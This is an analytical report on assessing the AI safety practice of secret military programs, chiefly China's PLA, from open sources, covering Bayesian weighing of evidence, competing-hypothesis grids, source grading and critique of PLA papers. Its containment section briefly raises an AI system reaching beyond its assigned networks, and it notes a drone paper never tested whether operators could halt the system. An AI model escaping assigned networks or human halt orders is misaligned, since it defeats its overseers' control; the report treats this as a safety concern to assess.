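# Judging the safety practice of secret state AI programs from open sources

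## What can be known about safety inside a secret AI program

Armed forces, intelligence services and security agencies in many countries now build or buy artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out targets in drone video, sort intercepted messages, draft operational plans or steer aircraft. Most of them publish little about it. A secret state AI program is AI work that one of these bodies runs, or pays others to run, without publishing its methods or failures. Foreign governments, arms-control negotiators and AI companies have reasons to ask how careful such a program is. Unless they have spies, they must rely on open sources, meaning information that anyone can obtain without espionage or legal compulsion. These include research papers, patents, tenders, regulations, speeches and leaked files that have been made public.

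Safety practice is what an organization actually does to keep its AI from failing or escaping control. Outsiders want to learn about this practice but almost never see it directly. Stokes (2024), in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, told a commission of the US Congress that China's military uses of AI were "still shrouded in secrecy".

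### The programs, and how much of them is on record

Secrecy is uneven, and the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, has left a surprisingly large public record. This is partly because it posts requests for proposal, which describe what it wants to buy and invite bids, to reach companies that have never sold to it. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gathered more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. Some explicitly discussed space warfare and hacking, which Beijing normally keeps quiet about. The original postings have since gone offline, so readers now depend on the researchers' copies.

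Russian forces have fought in Ukraine for years, and armies tend to capture and examine the weapons used against them, so the public record on Russia leans towards doctrine and captured hardware. Intelligence and security services generally publish less than armies do. Closed programs in the West are secret programs too, whatever one thinks of their governments. The Decoder reported that Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic, runs on classified US networks through partners such as the data firm Palantir and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Anthropic publishes test results for Claude, but outsiders can't learn from them how the people on the classified side check its work.

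Much of the evidence comes from China, where the Central Military Commission, chaired by Xi Jinping, leads the PLA. Mint's *Who is Zhang Shengmin?* reported at the end of October 2026 that a purge had reduced the commission from seven members to two, Xi and General Zhang Shengmin, previously the military's chief anti-corruption official. Five theater commands run operations by region. According to Stokes, the Strategic Support Force, which the PLA set up in 2015 for space, cyber and electronic warfare, seemed to control most of the PLA's resources for developing AI. The PLA dissolved it only months after he testified. Takshashila Institution's *New Frontiers in China's Military Organisation* (2025) describes its successors, the Information Support Force, the Cyberspace Force and the Aerospace Force. If a 2021 document makes a Strategic Support Force office responsible for testing, an analyst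 can't assume that anyone has that job today.

The PLA builds most of its AI with outside help, drawing on civilian companies and universities as well as state-owned arms conglomerates under a policy that Beijing calls military-civil fusion. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, looked at 338 organizations that had each won at least two AI-related PLA contracts in 2023 and 2024. Eleven of the top fifteen were state-owned firms or research institutions with defence ties. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 were companies that report no state ownership, and two-thirds of those companies were founded after 2010. Many of them almost certainly have informal or hidden links to the state, according to the paper. The goods can be quite ordinary. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access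 to Advanced U.S. Compute* mentions requests for DJI drones, Unitree robot dogs and iFlyTek algorithms. Responsibility for safety is then split between seller and user, so a military unit may carelessly use a product that a firm developed with care.

Some of these purchases involve large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and can then write, summarize, answer questions and produce code. Several well-known Chinese models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the model's numerical weights for download (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Anyone who downloads the weights can run and alter the model on private machines, where the developer can't see what they do with it. PLA buyers have asked for models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its weights. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to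 train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents in which military researchers had used the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models to train their own systems.

Unusually for a secret program, anyone can download and test the starting model that a PLA unit may be using. But these tests do not show which data and weapons the unit has connected to the model, who reads its answers, or what happens when the answers are wrong.

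### What counts as safety practice

Those arrangements break down into six parts, each of which might leave some mark outside the fence.

Testing before use means running trials to learn whether a system works and how it fails. Trials need ranges, simulators and measuring equipment, which somebody has to buy. McFaul and colleagues found test and evaluation technologies among the goods in the PLA's AI-related contract awards. In an independent review, people with no stake in delivering the system examine the results. The most likely trace of such a review is the name of the institute that ran a trial. If a paper or technical standard gives that name, an outsider can look up whether the institute answers to the developer.

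Human control covers the arrangements that let a person understand, approve, override or halt what the system does. The specification in a purchase request can help outsiders assess it. Probasco and colleagues describe one request for a system to control more than 80 airborne assets at the same time, at distances of over 200 miles. The number of assets gives some idea of how divided the operators' attention might be, though it doesn't show how many operators there would be.

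Containment and security mean keeping the AI within the networks and tasks its owners have assigned to it, and keeping thieves and saboteurs away from it. Contracts for isolated networks or monitoring software would be a sign of this work, but it matters which of the two aims they serve. Another PLA request sought a cyber defence platform with "honeypots", decoys that lure intruders so that defenders can study them. This guards against people breaking in, but it is no evidence that anyone is watching for an AI system that reaches beyond its assigned networks.

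Incident reporting exists where staff record failures and pass them to someone who can act on them. Outsiders will seldom see the reports, but they may see the results, such as a follow-up contract, a revised standard, or a journal article that describes one kind of fault in unusual detail. Finally, someone has authority to stop a system if they can refuse, pause or withdraw it against the wishes of people who want it. The obvious evidence is a published rule that names the office holding this authority. In *China’s military ‘gets final say on weapons’ with new combat-readiness rules*, Chan reported on regulations that give the PLA a direct say in the design and testing of its weapons. This is authority over suppliers, which is different from authority over a commander who is impatient to have the weapon. Evidence of the latter would be harder to find in published documents.

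Some traces are much better evidence than others. When someone uses the authority to stop a project, outsiders see only that the system never appears, which would also happen if the project ran out of money. Careless programs may buy test equipment nearly as often as careful ones. How far a trace should change an outsider's judgement depends on how likely it is in a careful program compared with a careless one, which statisticians express as a likelihood ratio.

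### What a state says, orders, pays for and does

Analysts of military AI often fail to distinguish four layers of evidence: the statements officials make, the orders and rules that leaders and ministries issue, the money agencies spend, and what units and laboratories actually do. Safety practice lies in the fourth layer.

Open sources on Chinese weapons testing document rules and spending. They offer less on how the testing is done, and the closest evidence is complaints from Chinese experts. Xi signed Regulations on the Test and Appraisal of Military Equipment, which set out the tasks, contents and management of trials, according to Grevatt's *China introduces equipment testing guidelines*. Contract awards show spending on test technology. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* found Chinese experts who appeared worried about the PLA's weak technical standards and weak testing and evaluation.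 The experts and the regulations may describe different years, so the complaints don't prove that the rules failed, but they do show why the rules shouldn't be read as a description of actual testing.

The evidence is more mixed for weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. China's official position on regulating them was ambiguous when Stokes testified, and he judged that none of the PLA's lethal weapons then appeared to have meaningful AI-enabled autonomy. An older CSET study, of contracts from 2020, noted that some PLA officers had serious reservations about such weapons while laboratories affiliated with the military worked on target recognition and fire control that could go into them. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that by October 2025 Reuters had seen two dozen tenders and patents in which the military was trying to make drones recognize and track targets and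 fly in formation with little human intervention. The spending and research have moved toward greater autonomy, and the officers' doubts may be sincere, but neither shows what rules a drone unit follows today.

Technical language can make an unverified claim look like a report of something done. Researchers at one Chinese institute claimed that their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this, and until someone does, it is evidence only of what the researchers said about their system.

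The table sets out the main types of open source, with the layer on which each bears most directly.

| Type of source | Layer it mostly bears on | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Official statements and policy papers | Says | Whether anyone acts on them |
| Military journals, textbooks and newspapers | Says, with glimpses of does | Whether the author speaks for the command |
| Laws, regulations, standards, Party documents | Orders | Compliance, and any secret rules |
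| Purchasing records | Pays for | Classified purchases; whether the product worked |
| Scientific papers and patents | Pays for, and does in the laboratory | Work that censors held back; use in the field |
| Staff movements and job advertisements | Pays for | What people do once in post |
| Defectors and former staff | Does | How typical their experience was, and their motives |
| Leaked files | Orders and does | What the leaker left out; sometimes, whether the files are genuine |
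| Satellite images and captured equipment | Does | Software, and the procedures around it |

The upper rows contain the richest sources, but the scarce or doubtful ones bear most directly on practice. Satellite images are less useful to outsiders here than they were for missiles and shipyards because, as Stokes pointed out, much military AI is software. Probasco and colleagues had thousands of documents but no information on how well the systems performed in tests or in operation. Nouwens (2025) concluded in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* that, without systematic and reliable access to information, nobody can accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI into its forces. Outsiders are therefore even less able to measure how carefully the PLA uses AI.

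### Care is not capability

Most of this literature assesses how good the PLA's AI is, which can easily be mistaken for evidence of how carefully the PLA uses it. A unit with an outdated image classifier may still be careful, running it only on recorded footage, having an officer check every output, and shelving it after a bad trial. Another unit may have an excellent model but carelessly connect it to live fire control after one impressive demonstration.

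Evidence that analysts collected to assess a program's capability may not show how carefully the program handles safety. Many PLA requests, for example, have small budgets and delivery deadlines of three to six months. Probasco and colleagues read this as experimentation and prototyping, with low expectations of each project. That helps in assessing capability, but it is consistent with both poor and good safety practice. The buyer may be rushing past proper trials, or may be buying cheap prototypes to learn what breaks before anyone relies on them.

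Evidence from civilian AI has the same limit. Nouwens suggests that Chinese civilian firms' success with AI tools for decision-making could serve as a rough measure of the PLA's likely progress towards AI-assisted command. That seems reasonable for capability, because the military can borrow the technology, but it is a poor guide to how carefully a particular unit will use it. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, assessed the models of seven leading Chinese developers and found threats that it called concrete, including security vulnerabilities. But those findings describe commercial products, and a military user could patch the weaknesses, isolate the model, or do neither.

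Safety and military effectiveness both depend on reliability, since a missile that hits the wrong ship is a failure on both counts. Every military therefore has its own interest in testing for reliability, and Grevatt reports that the Chinese testing regulations aim to improve the capability of home-built equipment. That interest is weaker for rarer problems, such as how a system behaves under jamming its designers did not anticipate, or whether an order to halt still gets through. To judge a program's safety, one needs to know what it tests for as well as how much it tests.

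A regime's wish for control could lead it to limit AI's role in command or to expand it. Stokes expected Chinese leaders to hesitate before giving AI a role in strategic decisions, because they insist on tight political control, especially over nuclear weapons. Nouwens raises the opposite possibility, that leaders who distrust their own generals might use AI-assisted command to get around disloyal officers. The purge of the Central Military Commission makes this possibility harder to dismiss.

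Much of the public argument about AI takes a rival's carelessness for granted. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the newsletter ChinaTalk that people who warn that China will jump ahead if America slows down are right, and that he does not think authoritarian countries would use powerful AI very well. At a hearing covered by Defense One (2026), the former homeland security official Frank Cilluffo said that China's Ministry of State Security, its civilian intelligence service, would now be looking at the companies that build the most advanced models. Such warnings about theft are more alarming if the thief will run a stolen model without safeguards. Some of the concern about China's AI is about bad intentions, such as the automated repression that Anthropic foresees in a world where China leads, and it would hold even if Chinese engineers tested their systems thoroughly. Concern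 about accidents and loss of control needs evidence about practice, but people often assume instead that the other side is reckless or, by mirror-imaging, that it reasons as their own side would. A government that wrongly assumes recklessness may race when it could have struck a deal, while one that wrongly assumes care may sign an agreement that the other side lacks the means to keep.

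## Choosing indicators and weighing the evidence

An analyst who wants to assume neither recklessness nor care has to decide, before looking at the evidence, what traces careful and careless programs would each leave in the public record. The analyst first splits the question "is it careful?" into narrow claims. They then write down rival explanations, list what each predicts, estimate how likely a search is to find those traces, and only then search and update their judgment.

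### From a broad question to claims that can fail

A program may test its AI thoroughly and still give nobody the authority to switch it off, so a single verdict on its safety practice would hide the difference. It is better to write separate claims for testing, independent review, human control and other practices, and to say which system, people and years each claim covers. "The PLA tests its AI" is almost impossible to refute, because somebody in the PLA surely tests something. A more useful claim is "In 2023 and 2024, an institute that did not answer to the developer ran trials of this drone controller before any unit used it", which could be refuted by evidence that the institute belonged to the developer.

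Merging the answers into one score is risky because the result depends on how the practices are related. Suppose an analyst thinks a program is 70% likely to follow each of three safety practices. If the practices are independent, the chance that the program follows all three is 34%. If they always occur together, it is 70%, and if they compete for the same small budget, it could be as low as 10%. An outsider seldom knows which of these is true, so it is more honest to report the answers separately.

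Each claim should also be compared with competing hypotheses. For the drone controller, there are four: an outside institute tests it and buys its test equipment through public tenders, an outside institute tests it but keeps its purchases secret, the developer is the only tester, or hardly anyone tests it. An indicator is an observable fact that is more likely under some of these hypotheses than under others. China's regulations on equipment trials are a poor indicator because they would exist under all four. A contract that accepts the supplier's own test report as sufficient proof is a better one, because a buyer who had an outside institute would have less reason to write it.

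### Bayes' rule in odds form

Once the analyst has an indicator, Bayes' rule says how far it should move a judgement. The rule is simplest in odds. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and a probability of 25% is odds of 1 to 3, or 0.33. The rule is then one multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The probability of a claim equals its odds divided by one plus its odds.

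The numbers in this example are invented. An analyst gives a 50% probability to the claim that a program tests its AI independently, then searches purchasing records and finds no tenders for independent tests. The analyst had estimated the probability of finding none at 0.6 if the program does test independently, since many test purchases never appear in public, and at 0.95 if it does not. The second figure is below 1 because a tender for something else could look like one for an independent test. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.95, or about 0.63, which lowers the probability of the claim from 50% to about 39%.

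In a hypothetical set of 200 programs, half test independently. The search finds nothing for 60 of the 100 that test and for 95 of the 100 that don't. Of the 155 programs for which it finds nothing, 60 (39%) do test.

The analyst next finds a complaint about weak testing in a military journal. Suppose the probability of such a complaint is 0.5 if the program tests independently and 0.8 if it does not. The likelihood ratio is 0.625, which lowers the odds of independent testing from 0.63 to 0.39 and its probability to about 28%.

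The result depends heavily on the starting point. With the same evidence, an analyst who began at 20% ends at 9%, and one who began at 80% ends at 61%. Two weak pieces of evidence can't settle a disagreement that wide, so analysts should report their starting point along with the result.

The estimates for the journal article are more doubtful than the arithmetic. Engineers who run serious trials discover faults, and some write about them, so complaints could be more common where testing is good. If the analyst put the probability of such an article at 0.6 for a program that tests and 0.5 for one that doesn't, the same article would raise the probability of the claim from 39% to 43%. Bayes' rule doesn't determine which pair of estimates is right, but using it requires the analyst to write a pair down, so colleagues can challenge it.

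### What silence is worth

In the example, the search had a 40% chance of turning up a tender from a program that tests independently. This is its detection probability, the chance that a practice, if it exists, would leave a trace in the sources searched. If a much better search would find 90% of the programs that test, an empty result has probability 0.1 if the program tests and still 0.95 if it does not. The ratio of the two is about 0.105, so finding nothing lowers the probability that the program tests from 50% to about 10%, a much larger drop than with the first search.

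If *d* is the detection probability and *f* is the chance of a misleading find when the practice doesn't exist, the likelihood ratio for an empty search is (1 − *d*) / (1 − *f*). When *d* equals *f*, the ratio is 1 and an empty search changes nothing. When *d* is smaller than *f*, it even makes the claim slightly more likely. As *d* approaches 1, an empty search comes close to refuting the claim. The table still uses the invented starting point of 50% and the 5% chance of a misleading find.

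| Detection probability | Claim after an empty search | Claim after finding a tender |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 46% | 80% |
| 40% | 39% | 89% |
| 60% | 30% | 92% |
| 80% | 17% | 94% |
| 90% | 10% | 95% |

A search that would probably miss the evidence can still support a claim strongly if it finds something, but finding nothing barely weakens the claim. At a detection probability of 20%, one genuine-looking tender raises the claim's probability by 30 percentage points, while an empty result lowers it by 4.

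The analyst can estimate detection probability by multiplying the probabilities of the steps needed for a search to find a trace. In the example, the program might have to buy something from outside (0.9), post the purchase publicly (0.7), and leave the posting online until somebody saves it (0.8), and the analyst's search terms would have to match it (0.8). This gives a detection probability of about 0.40. The third step is a concern when studying the PLA, whose requests for proposal have gone offline since researchers copied them. To reach 90% overall, each of the four steps would have to succeed about 97% of the time, which is unlikely for most searches of a secret program's purchases. The analyst can also run the same search on programs whose testing is already on record. If it finds 8 of 20, then 40% is a reasonable starting estimate, though probably too high, because programs on record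 are easier to find than secret ones.

The chance of detection also varies with the practice. A drone trial needs a range, aircraft and crews, while a test of a language model may need only a room and some chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports an earlier finding that, for around half of the innovations behind the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, developers needed less computing power than eight H100s, Nvidia chips made for data centres. Scher considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable. Secret data centres may also be hard to find, which is one reason *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips from the factory onwards. Both works are about AI development, not safety tests, but a test of an existing model can be as small as the experiments Scher describes.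 An outsider therefore learns very little from finding no sign of language-model testing, but more from finding no sign of drone trials.

Scher does see a use for open sources against people who make no effort to hide, since they may publish their findings or organize events. The same should hold for safety work. A program that has no reason to hide its tests is more likely to mention them, so its silence is more informative. Silence can be the most informative evidence when readers have good reason to expect articles, as they did when physics journals stopped discussing nuclear fission by 1942.

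Before they search, analysts need to estimate how likely the search is to find evidence of safety work if that work exists. After an empty result, an analyst who already suspects carelessness will be inclined to call the search thorough, while one who hopes for a treaty will be inclined to say that nobody could have found anything. If the estimate was written down as a number beforehand, readers can check whether either judgment departs from it.

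### When two sources are really one

The multiplication in the example is valid only if the missing tenders and the journal article are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether the program tests, neither item makes the other more or less likely. Evidence from open sources often fails this condition.

Suppose a newspaper summarizes the journal's complaint and a think tank then cites the newspaper. An analyst who counts these as three complaints, and multiplies the odds by 0.625 each time, lowers the claim's probability from 39% to 28%, then 20%, then 13%. But the newspaper and the think tank would have repeated the article whether or not the program tests, so their likelihood ratio is about 1, and the probability should stay at 28%. The likelihood ratio for a second item depends on how likely that item is *given the first*, if the claim is true and if it is false. A complaint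 from a colleague at the same institute falls between a copy and an independent source. If its probability, given the first complaint, is 0.7 where the program tests and 0.8 where it doesn't, the claim's probability drops only from 28% to 26%.

*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which uses many indicators to estimate whether AI systems are conscious, compares overlapping evidence to buying two newspapers that both relied on one wire service report. The second newspaper adds some evidence, because another editor thought the report worth printing, but less than a second reporter would. The Taipei Times account of Chinese drone tenders came from Reuters, so a reader who finds both stories still has only one investigation. Overlap in purchasing data can be less obvious. The two large studies of PLA purchasing in 2023 and 2024 share two authors, and one covers requests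 while the other covers contract awards, so a single purchase may appear in both.

*The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) distinguishes several reasons sources may agree. They may draw on the same evidence, as when two outlets quote one leaked file. They may share a background, as when two officers learned the same doctrine at the same academy. Or they may confer, as when two analysts read each other's drafts. In the experiments it reviews, ordinary people tended to miss the redundancy when sources shared evidence, but seemed to judge shared backgrounds more accurately.

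But dependence doesn't always weaken evidence. Pilditch and colleagues recall a result from the philosophy of science about measuring devices of unknown reliability. Repeated positive readings from one device can support a hypothesis better than single readings from several, because agreement suggests that the device isn't producing noise. The same can happen in the invented example. A censor who removes test tenders would probably also remove complaints about testing. If a complaint got through, censorship in this field may be loose, which would make the missing tenders stronger evidence than the analyst first thought.

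Combining other people's conclusions is harder than combining raw evidence. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that multiplying the odds from two probability reports is correct only if both reports are well calibrated, start from the same prior probability and rest on conditionally independent evidence. Even then, the shared prior must be counted only once. If two analysts both start at 20% and, on separate evidence, both end at 10%, multiplying their odds gives about 1%, because it counts the prior twice. Dividing the result by the prior odds gives about 5%. If both analysts had read the same article instead, the combined estimate would still be 10%.

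When a document can be read in more than one way, an analyst can average the probabilities under each reading. For example, a tender for "acceptance trials" might mean trials by an outside institute or trials by the seller. If the claim is 80% likely on one reading and 30% likely on the other, and the readings are equally plausible, the claim is 55% likely. Multiplying the odds would give 63%, but that wrongly treats the two readings as separate pieces of evidence.

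No general formula fixes all this. Bayesian networks, diagrams that record which facts influence which, can handle a few sources with known links. Pilditch and colleagues argue that current networks fail when the sources also talk to one another, even in a small group, and that faster computers wouldn't help. The consciousness study uses an unrealistic independence assumption, partly because estimating every correlation would be hard and could overfit the model. But it partly compensates by grouping related indicators under a shared heading, which limits their combined effect. Analysts of secret programs can do the same by tracing every item to its origin and counting all items with one origin as a group. They can then repeat the calculation with the items counted separately, and should say so if the conclusion changes.

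### A grid of rival hypotheses

Often the analyst has no defensible numbers, and a coarser method is more suitable. One such method is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed for intelligence analysts and described in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a collection based on articles he had written for internal use at the CIA. It uses a grid with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. The analyst works through the grid row by row, marking whether each item of evidence fits each hypothesis. This prevents the common habit of picking a favourite explanation and collecting everything that agrees with it. The grid below uses the four hypotheses about the drone controller, with invented evidence.

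| Evidence | Outside institute tests, buys openly | Outside institute tests in secret | Only the developer tests | Hardly any testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulations require trials | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Search finds no test tenders | Against | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Journal complains of weak testing | Weakly against | Weakly against | Fits | Fits |
| Contract accepts the supplier's own test report | Weakly against | Weakly against | Fits | Weakly against |

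The top row is the same for every hypothesis, so it can't help the analyst choose between them and is deleted. Heuer made the same point with an invented grid on whether Iraq would retaliate for an American bombing in 1993. Saddam Hussein's public statement fitted every hypothesis, because he might say one thing and do another.

After working across the rows, the analyst reads down each column, looking mainly for evidence against that hypothesis. Many facts will agree with almost any explanation, so Heuer held that the most probable hypothesis is usually the one with the least evidence against it. Here that hypothesis is testing by the developer alone. The analyst then checks which few items drive the result and how it would change if they were false or planted. Finally, the analyst reports the relative likelihood of all the hypotheses and names future observations that would change the ranking.

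The hypothesis of secret testing does well in the grid partly because it predicts that searches will find nothing, so a failed search can't count against it. Analysts should still include such a hypothesis. Before India's nuclear tests in 1998, American intelligence had reported no indication that India would test soon. Heuer thought a proper grid would have included the possibility that India was preparing a test and hiding it, and would have made analysts ask whether they could expect to see the preparations. But a hypothesis that explains every absence of evidence isn't worth much unless it also makes some other prediction. If an outside institute is testing the drone controller in secret, it still has to employ people, and job advertisements or later changes to technical standards might reveal the testing.

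The grid and the arithmetic are closely related. An analyst who sets the detection probability at 40% is in effect assuming that 40% of the programs that test would leave a findable tender. An empty search rules out those programs and leaves the other 60%. Unlike the grid, the arithmetic includes how plausible each hypothesis was at the outset and how strongly each piece of evidence counts against it. A simple count of the grid's marks gives a weak objection as much weight as a decisive one. The grid also does not account for dependence between pieces of evidence. The missing tenders and the supplier's contract come from the same purchasing records, so if a censor has thinned those records, both rows may mislead.

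Heuer drew his advice from cognitive psychology. *Applying Epistemology to Analysis* (2025), published by the CIA, argues that he misunderstood intelligence analysis by reducing it to psychology, when its purpose is to produce knowledge. That is a fair complaint about much of Heuer's book, but it has less force against his rule that evidence which fits every hypothesis equally well can't help an analyst choose between them. The rule follows from the likelihood ratio and would hold even for an analyst with no biases. Whether filling in grids makes analysts less biased is a separate question, which researchers such as Dhami and colleagues (2019) have studied.

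### Grading the source and the information

Some items of evidence in a grid deserve more trust than others. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH part 1)*, a walk-through by the cybersecurity group SANS ISC, adds a credibility level and a relevance level to each item. Many Western militaries and police forces grade the source separately from what it reports. A letter from A to F gives the source's reliability, and a number from 1 to 6 gives the information's credibility. The analyst gives an F or a 6 when unable to judge, so neither grade means that the source or information is bad.

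The separation matters because good sources sometimes pass on bad information and poor sources are sometimes right. A defector with an excellent record may repeat a rumour from another department. The Chinese institute that made the unverified claim about the speed of its DeepSeek-based system might get a C, because it is a real institute describing its own work, but the claim would get a 6. The top rating for information, 1, requires confirmation from independent sources, so three outlets quoting one leak do not qualify.

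*Analytic Standards* (2015), the rules for intelligence analysts from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), lists factors that are useful for choosing a source's letter grade. They include the source's access, motivation, expertise and possible bias, the age of the material, and the possibility of deliberate deception. Access is often the weak point of open sources. For example, a professor who writes about testing in a military journal may never have seen a trial.

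Grades should enter the calculation through the likelihoods. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a leaked memo shows an outside institute rejecting an AI system. A genuine memo of this kind is 1,000 times as likely to exist and leak where independent testing happens (0.2) as where it doesn't (0.0002). But a forger might produce the same memo with probability 0.01 in either case. Including that possibility raises the probabilities of seeing the memo to about 0.21 and 0.01, which cuts the ratio between them from 1,000 to about 20.

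*A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in forensics, compares one very strong piece of evidence with ten weaker, independent pieces that have the same nominal combined strength. Doubt about whether the evidence is sound weakens the single strong piece much more. Ten independent items that each double the odds together multiply the odds by 1,024, and doubt about any one item has little effect on the total. This favors patiently collecting dull documents over relying on a spectacular leak, provided the documents are independent.

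People often drop the uncertainty about a source once they have decided to believe it. Heuer gives the example of a report that is 75% likely to be true and that, if true, makes some event 75% likely. He multiplies the two and gets 56%. This leaves out the chance that the report is false and the event happens anyway. If the event is 50% likely when the report is false, the answer is 69%. Both figures are below the 75% that an analyst reaches by treating the report as a fact.

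### Wording probability and confidence

A judgement has two parts, probability and confidence, which people often confuse in ordinary speech. Probability is how likely something is, for example that the program tests independently. Confidence in that estimate depends on how much evidence there is, how good it is, and how well the analyst understands the subject. An analyst can be very confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but an outsider who gives 50% for a secret program because nothing is known about it should have almost no confidence in that figure.

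For probability, ODNI requires analysts to choose from fixed terms, each with a range.

| Term | Alternative | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

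The terms are coarse enough that 39% and 28% are both "unlikely", so a reader who sees only the word won't notice that the journal article changed the estimate. Printing the number beside the word solves this.

Confidence levels have no matching scale. The US National Intelligence University (NIU) traced their inconsistent use to the official standards, which told analysts to state a confidence level but did not define the levels. "Low confidence" may therefore mean different things in two reports, so it is safer to state the reasons along with the level. ODNI also forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. A sentence such as "We have high confidence that independent testing is unlikely" leaves many readers unsure whether the likelihood is high or low.

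For the invented program, an acceptable conclusion would be: "It is unlikely (about 28%) that this program tests its AI independently. We have low confidence in this judgement because it rests on one search that would miss most such tests and one journal article whose meaning is open to dispute." The explanation should also give the range of 9% to 61% that comes from using different starting points.

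Analysts can also describe their confidence by how easily new evidence would change their estimate. ODNI wants them to name indicators that would alter their judgement. Suppose a trial report from an outside institute is eight times as likely to appear if the program tests independently as if it does not. Finding one would raise the estimate from 28% to 76%. Another complaint from the journal article's author would hardly change it.

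## Reading scientific papers and patents, including the missing ones

An outside institute that publishes a report on its trials of a military AI system is most likely to do so in a scientific journal. Staff at PLA universities and academies need publications for their careers, as academics do elsewhere. Their papers name authors and employers, describe equipment, and occasionally report that something went wrong, so they show more of daily laboratory work than any regulation or speech does. But the authors usually want to show that an idea works, and security reviewers have normally cleared the text before an outsider sees it.

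### Building the set

Journalists tend to quote the most striking papers, so it is better to list institutions first and then collect everything they published on the subject in a fixed period, including the dull papers. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) drew on work from the Academy of Military Sciences, which is the PLA's top research institute, and from the state-owned arms groups AVIC (aircraft), NORINCO (land weapons) and CETC (electronics). The list should also include the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), the academies of the separate services, and the PLA units that sign papers with only a number.

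Names cause most of the trouble. A paper may list a civilian university first and a military partner further down. In *Embodied social perception intelligence for unmanned systems* (Fan, Shi and colleagues, 2025), the first two affiliations are schools of the Beijing Institute of Technology, and the third is the "Military Intelligence Institute" of the Academy of Military Sciences. That name is ambiguous in English because Chinese has separate words for machine intelligence and the intelligence that spies collect. The English spelling of people's names can also vary. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, a Jamestown Foundation study (Cheung and Lau, 2025), spells one cited author's name "Ma Yuexuan" in one note and "Ma Yuxuan" in another, though the Chinese characters are identical. Searching in Chinese avoids this problem, but subject terms need care. *Artificial Eyes*,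 a study by the commercial intelligence firm Recorded Future, points out that Chinese authors often write "large model" (大模型) for systems that may not generate text. The firm counted a document only when other details confirmed that the system did.

Researchers can build a list from index entries, but the entries don't show how anyone tested anything. The entry for Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Intelligence and its Application in Autonomous Unmanned Systems*, gives an abstract and an NUDT affiliation. These show that the authors hope for fully autonomous unmanned systems, but they don't describe any trials.

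With the set complete, the analyst sorts it by author and date. Recorded Future describes several articles from one information research centre at the Academy of Military Sciences. In November 2023 its researchers advised introducing generative AI into defence science intelligence gradually and evaluating its effectiveness afterwards. The following February, researchers there warned that the limits of ChatGPT-like systems in command and control could have catastrophic consequences. By August 2024 others at the centre were writing about unprecedented opportunities. The articles show that the centre knew about the risks. A later paper reporting the evaluation recommended in November 2023 would be much stronger evidence of its practice, so the analyst looks for one.

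### Reading the methods section

*Research on the Construction and Resource Optimization of a UAV Command Information* (2025), from the journal *Drones*, shows how much a methods section can reveal. Its authors work at the PLA Air Force Engineering University, PLA Unit 32705, NUDT and Beihang University. They built a system that uses large language models to help assign tasks to drones, and present it as a tool for emergency rescue. In the abstract, they claim a 44.7% cut in response time in "real-world field tests". They give the details later in the paper, partly in an appendix.

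| Test | Scale | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated failure of local computers | 30 drones, 800 tasks, 20% of computers failing | 88.4% of tasks completed |
| Simulated network-wide interruption | 30 drones | 45.2% of communications succeeded |
| Field test of response time | 50 tasks | 2.1 minutes, against 3.8 with the older system |
| Field test of a joint search | 8 drones, 2,000 square metres | 11.2 minutes, against 18.5 under manual command |
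| Field test of deliberate faults | 3 different faults, one case of each | The system carried on each time |

The bottom row matters most for safety and has the smallest sample. If a fallback works in its only trial, the usual 95% standard of confidence can't rule out a failure rate as high as 95%. Fifty successes in a row would lower that limit to about 6%, and about 300 would lower it to 1%. The test conditions were also easy, since nobody was trying to shoot down or deceive the drones. The paper treats manual command mainly as the slow alternative that its system beats, and none of the field tests it lists measures whether an operator could countermand or halt the system.

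Gaps between a paper's plan and its results are also worth checking. This paper's design includes simulated failures of up to 25% of the local computers, but its results stop at 20%. The last result may have been left out for an ordinary reason, such as a table that ran too long, or because it was bad.

The next check is whether the experiment was physically possible. The paper puts a 175-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 on the central servers, but the largest version Meta released had 70 billion. It also puts a compressed 70-billion-parameter model on vehicles with an RTX 3090, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The model would fit only if each parameter took up no more than about 2.7 bits, and 4 bits is already heavy compression. Part of the model could have been kept in slower memory, but that would make the quick responses harder to believe. The journal published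 the paper 46 days after receiving it, so peer review was no substitute for an independent trial.

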